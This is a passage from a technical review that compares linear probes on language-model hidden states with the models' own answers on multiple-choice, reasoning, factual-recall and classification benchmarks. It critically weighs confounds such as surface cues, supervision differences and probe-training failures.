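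The correlation does not show that the angle causes the gap. The knowledge probe is trained on the correct options and the prediction probe on the model's choices. On ARC-Challenge, where Qwen is right 91% of the time, these labels are nearly identical, so the probes should be similar. On TruthfulQA the labels differ on 41% of questions, so the probes should differ too. The angle may therefore mostly reflect how often the model is wrong on each test.

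A large angle also doesn't prove that two probes read different information. If the first two entries of a hidden state are always equal, a probe that reads only the first and one that reads only the second have directions 90° apart but always give the same score. The correlation between the two probes' scores is more informative. Among the tests Park and colleagues plotted, it was about 0.61–0.68 on those with large gaps and 0.97–0.99 on those with small gaps.

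### Hasty answers or a learned threshold?

Park and colleagues suggest that models do badly on truthfulness and bias tests because they tend to choose a definite answer even when they should abstain. BBQ fits this explanation well. A passage might mention an old man and a young man and ask which one forgot an appointment. If the passage gives too little information to tell, the correct option is "undetermined".

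"Undetermined" is correct on about half of the questions, but Llama chose it only 13% of the time on the age questions. It must have named someone on at least 37% of the questions when the correct answer was "undetermined". This mistake accounts for nearly all of its 40.1% error rate. The knowledge probe chose "undetermined" about half the time and reached 89.1% accuracy.

But the probe had the advantage of training on labelled questions, about half of which had "undetermined" as the correct answer. The model received no labelled examples. A probe can use this information if the hidden state encodes which position holds "undetermined" and how well the passage supports the other two options. It can then learn from the labels how much support to require before naming someone. A fixed preference for one position wouldn't work, because the order of the options varies.

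Such a threshold could explain much of the gap without any hidden knowledge of the individual answers. The probe would still need information from the hidden state, because always answering "undetermined" would score only about 50%, less than the model itself. To reach 89.1%, the probe must distinguish most of the passages that settle the question from those that don't. The result therefore shows that Llama's hidden states encode this distinction and that its answers reflect it poorly. It does not show that the model selects the right answer internally and then outputs a different one.

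Qwen's free-form replies are some independent evidence that the model can do better than its multiple-choice score. It answered 89.7% of the age questions correctly without a list of options, compared with 83.2% in multiple-choice form. The probe scored 92.5%. A second language model graded the free-form replies, so the comparison is only approximate.

### Shortcuts in TruthfulQA

On TruthfulQA, by contrast, Qwen scored only 41.7% on free-form questions, below its multiple-choice accuracy of 58.8% and far below the probe's 80.1%. Free-form questions are often harder, but the lower score is no evidence that the model could state the answers the probe found.

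The test also contains patterns in wording that a probe could learn. *Judging by the Cover* (2026), an audit of truthfulness benchmarks, found that 25% of TruthfulQA's true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. A classifier that used only six features of an answer's wording, such as length, hedging and negation, correctly labelled 68.9% of individual answers as true or false without seeing the question, compared with 50% for guessing.

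This audit used the newer two-option version of TruthfulQA, introduced in *New, Improved Multiple-Choice TruthfulQA*. TruthfulQA's creators chose its false answers by hand to resemble the true ones in format and length where possible. The older multiple-choice version may be easier to exploit. The paper explains that they originally wrote many of the reference answers as paraphrases of one another, and that showing all the options at once allows simple test-taking tricks. For example, if two options mean the same thing, neither can be the only correct one.

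Surface cues are unlikely to explain all of the probes' accuracy. The classifier in *Judging by the Cover* scored a random true answer above a random false one 71.5% of the time. If the scores of true and false answers follow bell curves of equal width, it would pick the true answer out of four about 49% of the time, while the probes reached 76–80%. But a probe could combine surface cues with the information the model already uses, so these cues might well account for part of the probes' 20-point lead over the model.

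Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found even larger gains on TruthfulQA in *Correctness Is a Direction*. They joined each question to one candidate answer at a time and read the hidden state at the end of the answer. Using fifty labelled questions, they computed the average difference between the states for correct and incorrect answers, then scored new candidates by how far their states pointed in the direction of this difference. In five models with between one and eight billion parameters, this method's accuracy was between 72.1% and 81.2%, 38.1 to 51.8 points above the models' own scores.

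Armstrong and colleagues used a weaker baseline than Park and colleagues, however. They took the model's answer by scoring each answer string without showing the model the other options, and this baseline scored between 28.7% and 39.5% on TruthfulQA. On ARC-Challenge and MMLU, they report gains of up to 32 points. Park and colleagues let the models choose from a list, and their probes gained nothing on ARC-Challenge and little on most of MMLU. The models and prompts also differ, but much of the larger gain probably comes from the scoring method. A probe that reads the hidden state at the end of each answer can also easily pick up cues in the wording.

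### Weak transfer between tests

If a probe read a general signal of correctness, a probe trained on one test should also work on others. Park and colleagues checked this in Llama with an intervention that shifts the hidden state to make the model follow the knowledge probe. They applied the intervention on one test using probes from another, and measured the change in agreement. Many combinations improved agreement only a little, and some reduced it.

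Transfer succeeded mostly between similar tests. Probes from the language part of BBH raised agreement on GSM8K by 4.8 points. Probes from TruthfulQA raised it on BBQ's age questions by 5.7 points, compared with at least 15 points for probes from the age questions themselves. Transfer also varied between tasks in the same collection. With probes from GSM8K or the algorithmic BBH tasks, the model gained on questions about dates and tables but lost more than it gained on film recommendations and humorous misspellings of names.

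The probes transferred from TruthfulQA to BBQ even though TruthfulQA labelled its four options with numbers and BBQ labelled its three with letters, so they can't simply have learned to favour certain symbols. But they may have learned to pick out the more cautious option. TruthfulQA's true answers are more often hedged or negative than its false ones, and the correct answer on BBQ is often "undetermined", so this would help on both tests whether or not the model knew the answers.

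Armstrong and colleagues found a similar pattern. A direction computed from ARC-Challenge beat the model by 6 to 20 points on related MMLU subjects but did not work on TruthfulQA. In two of the three models they compared, the directions for ARC-Challenge, MMLU and TruthfulQA were almost at right angles to one another. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that models represent several independent kinds of correctness.

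The same results would appear if each direction partly captured patterns specific to its own test. Weak transfer is consistent with both explanations, and differences in prompt format may also contribute to it. Weak transfer is still a reason not to treat the gap as a measure of a single body of general knowledge that the model fails to use.

### Reasoning tests

For reasoning tests, Park and colleagues propose another explanation. Models trained to write out intermediate steps may not fully use their internal representations when they have to answer at once. On GSM8K, Qwen solved 91.6% of the problems in free-form replies but only 47.8% when it had to choose an option immediately. A probe at the end of the prompt recovered only 2.5 points of this 44-point difference, which suggests that most of the missing answers are not in the hidden state in a linearly readable form.

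On the same test, the probe again did not gain on the model as model capability increased. It scored 46.7% for Qwen3 4B, against the model's 47.1%, and 56.6% for Qwen3 14B, against the model's 63.5%.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, compared knowledge and reasoning more directly. They trained option probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and OLMo 3 7B Instruct, again at the last token of the prompt. Two of their tests, SciQ (science) and BioMixQA (biomedicine), mainly require knowledge. The other two, LogiQA and MathQA, mainly require reasoning. Their baseline was the score from always choosing the most common correct letter.

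On the knowledge tests, probe accuracy rose through the middle and later layers in all three models. In Qwen, the best probe beat the baseline by 69 points on SciQ and 22 on BioMixQA. On the reasoning tests, the best probes for Llama and OLMo reached only 29–34%, against baselines of 24% and 28%. Qwen's best probes reached 46% on LogiQA and 35% on MathQA.

Wang and colleagues used a different prompt template for each kind of test, so the weak results on reasoning tests might have come from the template rather than the questions. The knowledge template ended with "The answer is". The reasoning template also asked the model to place its thinking and final answer between markers, and then supplied an empty thinking block.

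To check this, they ran all four tests under both templates. Averaged over the three models, the best probes still scored higher on the knowledge tests under either template, so the template does not fully explain the contrast. The tests also differ in other ways. Wang and colleagues note that wrong options in reasoning tests are often near misses worded like the correct answer, which could make them harder to tell apart.

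A probe does not necessarily outscore the model just because it can easily read the answers from the hidden state. SciQ has four options, so the baseline is at least 25% and Qwen's best probe must have scored at least 94%. Qwen scored 94.7% in a separate evaluation that used different prompts. On LogiQA, Qwen scored 53.8% and its best probe scored 46%. But each LogiQA probe had only about 520 training questions, so its lower score may reflect too little training data as well as information missing from the hidden state.

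## When do probes score lower than the model?

A trained linear probe can score below the model because training did not find a good probe, even though the hidden state holds everything the model uses to answer, as happened with Llama 3 70B on MMLU. A probe can also score lower because the model works out its answer in writing, while the probe reads a hidden state from before that work, as happens with school mathematics problems.

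### Llama 3 70B on six tests

Chételat and colleagues compared the letter scores of Llama 3 70B with classifiers trained on its frozen hidden states. Besides MMLU, LogiQA and HellaSwag, they used AQuA (algebra problems with five options), CosmosQA (questions about everyday situations described in a short passage) and MedMCQA (medical questions). Every prompt ended with "Answer:", and every classifier used the hidden state at the last token.

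The paper calls the model only "Llama3 70B" and uses prompts without a chat template, so the model could be either the base or the instruction-tuned version. The paper describes the last layer's hidden state as the vector before normalisation, but Llama 3 uses RMSNorm, so a linear probe on that vector can still reproduce all of the model's choices.

The table gives accuracy in percent for the model and five classifiers:

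- The logit probe is a logistic regression on the option logits.
- The linear probe is a logistic regression on the last layer's hidden state.
- The compressed probe is a logistic regression on the states of the last ten layers, after principal component analysis has reduced them to the directions in which they vary most.
- The small network reads the last layer's state through 32 hidden units.
- The all-layer network reads the states of all 80 layers.

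| Test | Training questions | Model | Logit probe | Linear probe | Compressed probe | Small network | All-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 68,226 | 36.5 | 36.9 | 44.1 | 38.5 | 43.5 | 47.2 |
| CosmosQA | 20,209 | 78.4 | 79.7 | 71.2 | 79.7 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| HellaSwag | 31,924 | 82.2 | 83.6 | 81.5 | 84.1 | 85.1 | 87.2 |
| LogiQA | 12,567 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 60.8 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 66.6 |
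| MedMCQA | 127,975 | 83.6 | 83.8 | 81.5 | 83.7 | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| MMLU | 99,842 | 73.9 | 73.8 | 65.9 | 73.9 | 73.7 | 74.1 |

The linear probe scored below the model on five of the six tests. It was 8.0 points lower on MMLU and 7.2 lower on CosmosQA, but 7.6 higher on AQuA. The 95% confidence intervals on MMLU are only about 0.8 points either way, so chance variation in the test questions can't explain the 8-point gap.

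The all-layer network scored highest on every test, though its lead over the model on MMLU was not statistically significant. Its gains were largest on questions where the model's two highest option probabilities were closest. The gain of nearly 11 points on AQuA may be partly due to overlap between the training and test questions. Chételat and colleagues split AQuA's original training set at random, so if it contains near-copies of the same problem, some will have ended up in both.

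### Why the MMLU loss does not mean missing information

The model chooses its answers by applying a linear rule to the same hidden state that the probe reads, and it got 73.9% of the MMLU questions right. The probe's score of 65.9% therefore shows only that its training failed to find a much better rule that was available.

The measured probe–output gap has two parts:

measured gap = gap of the best linear probe − shortfall of the trained probe

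The measured gap is the best possible linear probe's lead over the model minus the trained probe's shortfall from that best probe, and neither part can be negative. On MMLU the measured gap is −8.0 points, so the shortfall is at least 8.0 points, and larger if the best probe would have beaten the model. On AQuA the measured gap is +7.6 points, so the best probe would beat the model by at least 7.6 points. Apart from sampling noise, a positive gap is therefore a minimum for how much a linear probe could gain over the model. A negative gap is not evidence that the hidden state lacks information, since it can result from the trained probe's shortfall alone.

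The small network reached 73.7% on MMLU from the same vector, and the model's own linear rule did just as well. The network's lead over the linear probe is therefore not evidence that the state encodes the answers in a nonlinear form that a linear probe can't read.

Chételat and colleagues also fine-tuned the model itself with QLoRA, a low-compute method that adds small trainable matrices inside the layers. The fine-tuned model reached 90.7% on CosmosQA, over 10 points more than any classifier on the frozen states, but only 75.0% on MMLU. Fine-tuning changes how the model computes its hidden states, so information that was hard to read from the original states can become usable.

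### What can go wrong in training a probe

A hidden state with 8,192 entries gives the probe many chances to fit accidents of its training questions. Linear discriminant analysis, a close relative of logistic regression, gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose there are two equally common options, and the states for each form a bell-shaped cloud of the same shape. Let Δ be the distance between the centres of the clouds, measured relative to their spread. The best linear rule then has accuracy Φ(Δ/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A rule estimated from n training questions with d-entry states, without any regularisation, has an accuracy of about

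Φ( (Δ²/2) · √(1 − d/n) / √(Δ² + 4d/n) )

If the best rule scores 80% and d is 8,192, a probe scores about 64% with a training set the size of LogiQA's and about 78% with one the size of MMLU's.

The probe for MMLU lost the most, even though MMLU had the second most training questions, while the probe for LogiQA, which had the fewest, lost only 3.5 points. A shortage of training questions may therefore explain the loss on CosmosQA, but not most of the loss on MMLU.

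On MMLU, the training questions may have been too different from the test questions. Chételat and colleagues used MMLU's own training, validation and test split, and do not say where the 99,842 training questions come from. That number matches the size of the auxiliary training set distributed by MMLU's creators, who assembled it from other tests, largely of reading comprehension. A probe trained on that set would have to generalize to 57 academic subjects it was not trained on.

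Park and colleagues trained and tested their probes on questions from the same MMLU subjects. With 9,800 to 15,000 training rows per subject group, their probes scored between 0.6 points below the model and 3.4 points above it. They used smaller models and kept the version of each probe that did best on validation questions, so the two studies differ in more than the training data. But the comparison suggests that a probe for MMLU doesn't need 100,000 training questions if the questions come from the subjects it is tested on.

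The difference in questions can't be the whole explanation either, because the compressed probe and the small network learned from the same training set and lost almost nothing. It probably lowers the score most when the probe can also use thousands of minor directions in the hidden state, some of which predict the answer only in the training questions. Compression removes many of these directions, but it can also remove useful ones, which would explain why the compressed probe gained only 2.1 points on AQuA, compared with 7.6 for the ordinary linear probe.

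The number of adjustable weights is a poor guide to the risk of overfitting. The small network has about 262,000 weights, eight times as many as the linear probe, but Chételat and colleagues stopped training it when its results on the validation questions stopped improving. They do not describe how they fitted or regularised the logistic regressions they used as linear probes.

Regularisation usually means adding a penalty such as

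(α/2) · ‖W‖²

to the training loss, where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. If α is too small, the probe memorises. If α is too large, the weights shrink towards zero, and a probe with zero weights ignores the hidden state altogether. Neither extreme brings the probe closer to the model's own rule.

The scale of the entries matters too. If one entry varies a hundred times as much as another, the second needs a weight a hundred times as large to have the same influence, so the penalty falls mostly on the second. Unequal scales also slow the numerical search for the best weights, and a search that ends too soon can stop far from the minimum, even though the training problem is convex.

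### What a fair probe needs

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) fit their probes carefully in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. The probes classify individual hidden states from a model's written reasoning. They rescale every entry to the same spread and run the search until the slope of the loss is almost zero in every direction. They choose α from eight values between 0.0001 and 1,000 by cross-validation, and never test a probe on a question used to train it or choose α.

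Even so, the weights depended heavily on the training questions. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, so any two versions shared three-quarters of their training questions. The two least similar versions typically had weight vectors 33–35° apart. The difference between the average states of the two classes was far more stable, at about 8°. The instability of the weights is another reason not to read much into their exact direction.

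As a further precaution, a probe that will be compared with the model's answers should start from the output layer's weights. The experimenter copies the rows for the option letters into the probe, sets the offsets to zero and trains it on the normalised hidden state. Before training, this probe makes exactly the same choices as the model. *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026) uses the same kind of initialisation in a method for reasoning without writing out words. It copies the output layer's rows for a chosen set of tokens into a new linear map, then trains the map freely.

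Starting from the right weights isn't enough, because training on unsuitable questions can still lead away from them. One remedy is to change the penalty to

(α/2) · ‖W − W₀‖²

where W₀ contains the output layer's rows. A strong penalty then keeps the probe close to the model's rule instead of pulling it towards zero.

The other remedy is to include the untrained probe among the candidates when choosing the best version on validation questions. MMLU's validation set has 1,531 questions, so an accuracy near 74% has a standard error of about 1.1 points. If the validation questions resemble the test questions, a loss of 8 points would be obvious, and the experimenter would keep the untrained probe, which applies the model's own rule. A probe chosen this way should score below the model only by about the sampling noise.

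The logit probe is a useful check because it has very few parameters. In Chételat and colleagues' results, it never scored more than 0.2 points below the model. If a probe on the full hidden state scores well below the logit probe, the problem is in how the hidden-state probe was trained.

### Answers that depend on written steps

Better training would not close the gap on mathematics problems. On GSM8K, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 44 points higher when it could reply freely than when it had to choose an option immediately, and Park and colleagues' probe recovered only 2.5 of those points. The probe read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any steps, so we can't expect that state to contain the result of those steps.

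The free-form test also differs from the multiple-choice one in having no answer options. Mehrafarin and Konstas isolated the effect of step-by-step reasoning by giving instruction-tuned models the same GSM8K questions without options and changing only the instruction, either to answer immediately or to reason step by step. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 20% with an immediate answer and 90% with step-by-step reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 9% and 85%.

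If Llama could work out 9% of the answers immediately and guessed among four options on the rest, it would score about 32%. It scored 32.6% on Park and colleagues' multiple-choice version. For Qwen, the same calculation gives 40%, and the actual score was 47.8%. The comparison is rough because the prompts differ, but it suggests that much of the immediate accuracy on GSM8K comes from guessing, leaving little for a probe to detect.

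Written steps help because a model has a fixed number of layers in which to compute each token. When it writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result as input for the next step. Qwen's written reasoning on the GSM8K problems averaged 248 tokens. A probe would have to read a position after those steps to use their result.

Reasoning steps do not help on every task. On film recommendations, Llama scored 63% when it answered immediately and 53% when it reasoned first. A probe at the end of the prompt is therefore at a disadvantage mainly on tasks where the model needs those steps to compute the answer.

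### Can the prompt's hidden state already contain the solution?

Mehrafarin and Konstas found that changing a single hidden state can replace most of the written reasoning. For each question, they took the hidden states from the model's own reasoning and inserted them, one at a time, at the last token of a prompt for an immediate answer. On average over 25 tasks, 17% of the states led to a correct answer in Llama and 28% in Qwen.

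From the average recovering state c⁺ and the average failed state c⁻ of each question, they computed the direction

c⁺ − 0.5 · c⁻

and turned the prompt's last hidden state to point that way, keeping its length. Mean accuracy with the immediate-answer prompt rose from 46% to 85% for Llama and from 52% to 86% for Qwen. On GSM8K, Llama went from 9% to 86%. It wrote 39 tokens per question on average, compared with 179 for its full reasoning, so it still worked through short steps.

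The full rotation replaces the direction of the original state with one built from the model's written reasoning, so this result does not show that the solution was already present at the end of the prompt. The rotation also depends on the correct answer, which Mehrafarin and Konstas used to decide which states were recovering. On a yes-or-no question, this procedure may simply pick out states that push the model towards the right word.

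Two further results support this reading. When Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the directions over all questions in a task, accuracy stayed at about the level of the immediate answers. Trying to predict each question's direction from the prompt alone brought no improvement either. The experiment shows that a hidden state can lead the model to a correct answer with little writing, but not that the model computes such a state when it first reads the question.

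### Longer reasoning and forecasts of success

A probe at the end of the prompt may still predict whether the model will answer correctly, though the prediction does not identify the right answer. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained such probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model with low, medium and high reasoning settings. They labeled each prompt by whether the most frequent of five generated answers was correct.

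Lugoloobi and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure (0.5 is chance). Averaged over three mathematics tests, the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 at the low setting to 0.64 at the high setting, where a small nonlinear network reached 0.76. They conclude that longer reasoning makes the signal less linearly separable, but that a nonlinear probe can recover part of it.

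The results for the separate tests make this conclusion much weaker:

| Test | Linear, low | Linear, high | Nonlinear, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.823 |
| GSM8K | 0.767 | 0.680 | 0.610 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.731 | 0.375 | 0.858 |

The nonlinear network beat the linear probe only on AIME 2025, a competition test with 30 questions. At the high setting, GPT-OSS answered 28 of them correctly, so both AUROC values depend on how the probes ranked just two failures. On MATH, which has 5,000 test questions, the linear probe did not get worse.

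Better evidence for a loss of readability comes from Lugoloobi and colleagues, who used probes to predict the share of generated answers that were correct on a set of 2,975 competition problems. The rank correlation between the linear probe's predictions and the actual success rates fell from 0.58 at the low setting to 0.40 at the high setting. The nonlinear network did worse than the linear probe at every setting, falling from 0.44 to 0.11. This decline could have the same cause as the probe's poor result on GSM8K, because with longer reasoning more of what determines success happens after the prompt.

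Other studies that predicted a model's success or errors also found little benefit from nonlinear probes. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) estimated the expected reward of a model's answers from the hidden states of Qwen3-4B. The linear estimates correlated at 0.834 with the actual values, compared with 0.814 for the best of seven nonlinear networks. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that linear probes detected errors in written reasoning at least as well as nonlinear ones, though its comparison used only 100 examples from one model.

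Even when linear and nonlinear probes fail, the hidden state may contain information the model can use. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment by Nadaf with function vectors, which make a model perform a particular task when added to its hidden states. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, these vectors changed the output as intended, although Nadaf could not read the answer from the hidden state with a two-layer probe, a tuned lens or the logit lens.

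## How much does the hidden state hold beyond the greedy answer in other tasks?

On factual questions, number comparisons and the classification of requests, linear probes have beaten language models' own answers by 1 to 48 percentage points. The largest gaps shrink a lot when the comparison is fairer, for example when the model gets a second question, a few examples or the same training labels as the probe, though a small gap usually remains.

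### Ranking answers to factual questions

A greedy answer is only one of the answers a model can give, and it may be wrong even if the right answer was almost as probable. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore measured a model's knowledge by how well a scoring method ranks many candidate answers. For each question, they formed every pair of one correct and one plausible but wrong answer, and computed

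K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

If K is 1, every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. K only compares answers to the same question, so a method can't raise it by recognising which questions are easy.

An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score may use its hidden states. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score. Nobody can test every external score, so they used three:

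- the probability of the answer string
- the same probability normalised for length
- P(True), which comes from a second prompt that shows the model a proposed answer and asks whether it is correct

The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's hidden state after it processed the question and a candidate answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 questions that the model answered correctly by greedy decoding, pairing each question with that answer and a wrong one sampled from the model. About 1,700 test questions asked for spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each, they sampled 1,000 answers in addition to the greedy one. On 64% of questions, the model did not produce the correct answer from the database, so they added it.

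One question is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. The correct candidates are "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and the four wrong ones include BMW, which makes an engine called the B58. Of the eight pairs of a correct and a wrong candidate, Gemma 2 9B's string probabilities ranked three correctly, P(True) ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

The probe had the highest average K for all three models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B) on all four kinds of question. Its relative lead over the best external score was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. The lead averaged 40% across the three models, which would mean, for example, a K of 0.70 instead of 0.50.

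P(True) was always the best external score. For Llama, the probe's lead over P(True) was much smaller than its lead over the two string-based scores. Much of what Llama's hidden states hold beyond its generated answers can therefore also be obtained from its output, by asking it to check an answer. The comparison gives the probe an advantage, because it was trained on 4,000 labelled answers, while the P(True) prompt contained no examples.

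A large lead in K also doesn't guarantee a large gain in accuracy. The table shows the percentage of questions each method answers correctly when it picks one of the 1,000 samples.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 |
| Most frequent sample | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 |
| Highest string probability | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 |
| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 |
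| Highest probe score, correct answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 |
| Perfect selection from the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 |

The probe gained only 1.0 to 3.3 points of accuracy over the greedy answer, and 0.5 to 2.0 over the string probability. Gemma had the largest lead in K but the smallest gain in accuracy. This is possible because K counts pairs far down the ranking, while accuracy depends only on the top candidate.

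### Correct answers that never appear in 1,000 samples

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the database's answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never generated that answer. On average, 7.2% of questions passed Gekhman and colleagues' stricter test, which required that no sample was correct in any wording and that the correct answer's string probability was below 1%.

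Luck can explain only a few of these cases. The counts for the spouse questions imply more than 200 distinct candidates per question, so a random score would rarely put the right one first. The wording of the answers may have helped the probe, however. The correct answers in its training set all matched the database's wording, so it could have learned to favour names in that form, and the added answers came from the same database.

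A model can also produce answers that don't appear in a thousand samples from one prompt. The prompt limited the models' replies to the answer alone. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared models with reasoning mode on and off, drawing up to 100 answers per question. For Qwen3 32B on a set of short factual questions, reasoning nearly doubled the share of questions with at least one correct answer.

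Some of the benefit came from the extra computation alone. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, raised its accuracy from 45.7% to 55.4%. The questions came from EntityQuestions, which *Inside-Out* also used.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion without using hidden states. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it in the context of the original Wikipedia passage, and as known if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without reasoning. Across the models tested, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known.

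Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may draw out knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals. Neither study tested whether reasoning recovers the same answers that a probe ranks first. But both show that judging a model by its direct answers can badly underestimate what it can say.

### Detecting errors in written answers

An earlier study, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* by Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), trained linear probes to predict whether a model's written answer was correct. The probes worked best at the last token of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table compares the probes with the best score based on the model's output, which was either P(True) or a summary of the answer's token probabilities. The values are AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

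| Model | Test | Best output score | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | WinoBias (gender stereotypes) | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Math | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | WinoBias | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Math | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The probe's lead ranges from 0.04 to 0.33 and is largest on the bias test, much like the gaps on multiple-choice tests. The output scores were computed without training labels, so part of the lead may come from what the probe learned about each test.

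The probes transferred poorly. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the others. Most AUROC values were above 0.5, partly because the researchers also counted a probe as successful when its predictions were consistently reversed. But the probes rarely outperformed the best logit-based score. The exceptions were mostly between similar tasks, such as two tests of factual recall or two of common sense. Most of the information that carries over between different tasks is therefore already available from the output.

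Orgad and colleagues also used the probe to choose among 30 sampled answers. For Mistral, this raised accuracy by 30–40 points on some groups of questions, mainly those where the model usually answered wrongly or had no consistent answer. But they grouped the questions by how the model had answered them, so greedy accuracy was bound to be low there. On Gekhman and colleagues' questions, which were not grouped this way, the average gain was 2.5 points.

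A selector may not need hidden states to pick a correct answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a test on 39 questions, each with four sampled answers, some right and some wrong. A probe picked a correct answer 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. A selector that used only surface features, such as the answer's length and whether it was complete, did so 35 times. Most groups of four contained an answer with no readable result, and avoiding it was often enough to pick a correct one. Orgad and colleagues compared their probe with greedy, random and majority choices, none of which would reveal such a shortcut.

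### Comparing numbers in different notations

Number comparisons have definite correct answers, whereas grading written answers can introduce errors. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. A linear probe read the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent.

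| Model | Model's answer, one example | Probe | Model's answer after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 | 95.6 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2 | 97.4 | 84.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4 | 93.5 | 87.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 |
| Average | 57.3 | 96.4 | 91.6 |

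The probe learned from 8,000 labelled pairs, while the model saw one example in its prompt. The second number was larger in that example, and Llama 2 and Mistral almost always answered with the second number. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the numbers in the example, Llama 2 always chose the first. Llama 2 scored about 50% because it copied the position of the example's answer, so its score is weak evidence about whether it could compare the numbers.

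More examples helped every model, but the benefit levelled off at around five. The seven small models still performed at about chance when the two numbers were within about 7% of each other.

Fine-tuning gives a fairer comparison, because the model learns from the same 8,000 pairs as the probe. Ordinary fine-tuning, without the extra probe loss that Yuchi and colleagues also tried, raised the models' average accuracy to 91.6%. This reduced the average gap from 39 points to 5, so the difference in supervision could explain up to seven-eighths of the original gap. The share may be smaller, because fine-tuning also changes the hidden states and may have taught the models to make comparisons they could not make before.

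The probe may also do part of the computation itself. Yuchi and colleagues found that a linear probe could read the logarithm of each number at that number's last token. In Mistral 7B, the typical error was about 2.3% of the number's size. If both logarithms are also linearly readable at the end of the prompt, a linear probe can subtract one from the other and so compare the numbers even if the model has not.

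In four of the seven models, however, the trained classifier remained much more accurate on close pairs than probes that estimated the numbers or their ratio. Yuchi and colleagues take this as a sign that those four models compare the numbers. In the other three, the hidden state may contain only the sizes of the two numbers.

### Classifying what a request requires

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, tested whether a model's hidden state shows what kind of help a request needs, before the model begins to reply. They asked three yes-or-no questions about each request:

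- Does it need information from an outside source?
- Does it need calculation or other processing?
- Does it change anything in the outside world?

For instance, a request to calculate the tip on a restaurant bill of a stated amount and enter the sum in an expense report needs no outside information, but it does need processing and it changes something. A joint answer is correct only if all three parts are correct.

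For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the probes' joint accuracy on 920 test requests was 94.0%, while the model's own answers scored 68.0%. The probes were right and the model wrong on 29.6% of requests, and the reverse was true on 3.6%. In the other three models, the accuracy gap was between 25 and 38 percentage points.

The probes learned from 1,600 labelled requests, while the prompt gave the model written definitions and four examples, too few to cover the eight label combinations. Some of the labels also depend on conventions that are hard to guess. For example, a request to find a hotel counts as changing nothing, even if the user obviously intends to book one. The prompt stated this rule, and Llama trailed the probe by only 1.2 points on the question of outside effects, compared with 18.5 points on the question of outside information.

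Choo and colleagues also trained three classifiers on the same 1,600 labels without using the four models' hidden states. Two used only counts of words or short character sequences, and the third used a general-purpose text encoder. They scored between 83.3% and 86.0%, at least 15 points above Llama's own answers. Training on the labels and the wording of the requests is therefore enough to gain about 18 of the 26 points by which the probe beat Llama, and between 65% and 83% of the probe's lead over each of the other three models.

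The remaining 8 points in Llama suggest that the hidden states hold something these simpler classifiers miss. A second test, with 220 requests worded to mislead, supports this. One request asks how many cables a report titled "Current Stock" lists, but already states the number. Llama's probes scored 60.5% on these requests, and the other classifiers scored at most 38.6%. The probes therefore used more than surface wording, though their accuracy also fell by over 30 points. Choo and colleagues report the models' own answers only for the main test, so we don't know whether the models would have done worse than their probes on the misleading requests.

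### Correcting the output with a single number

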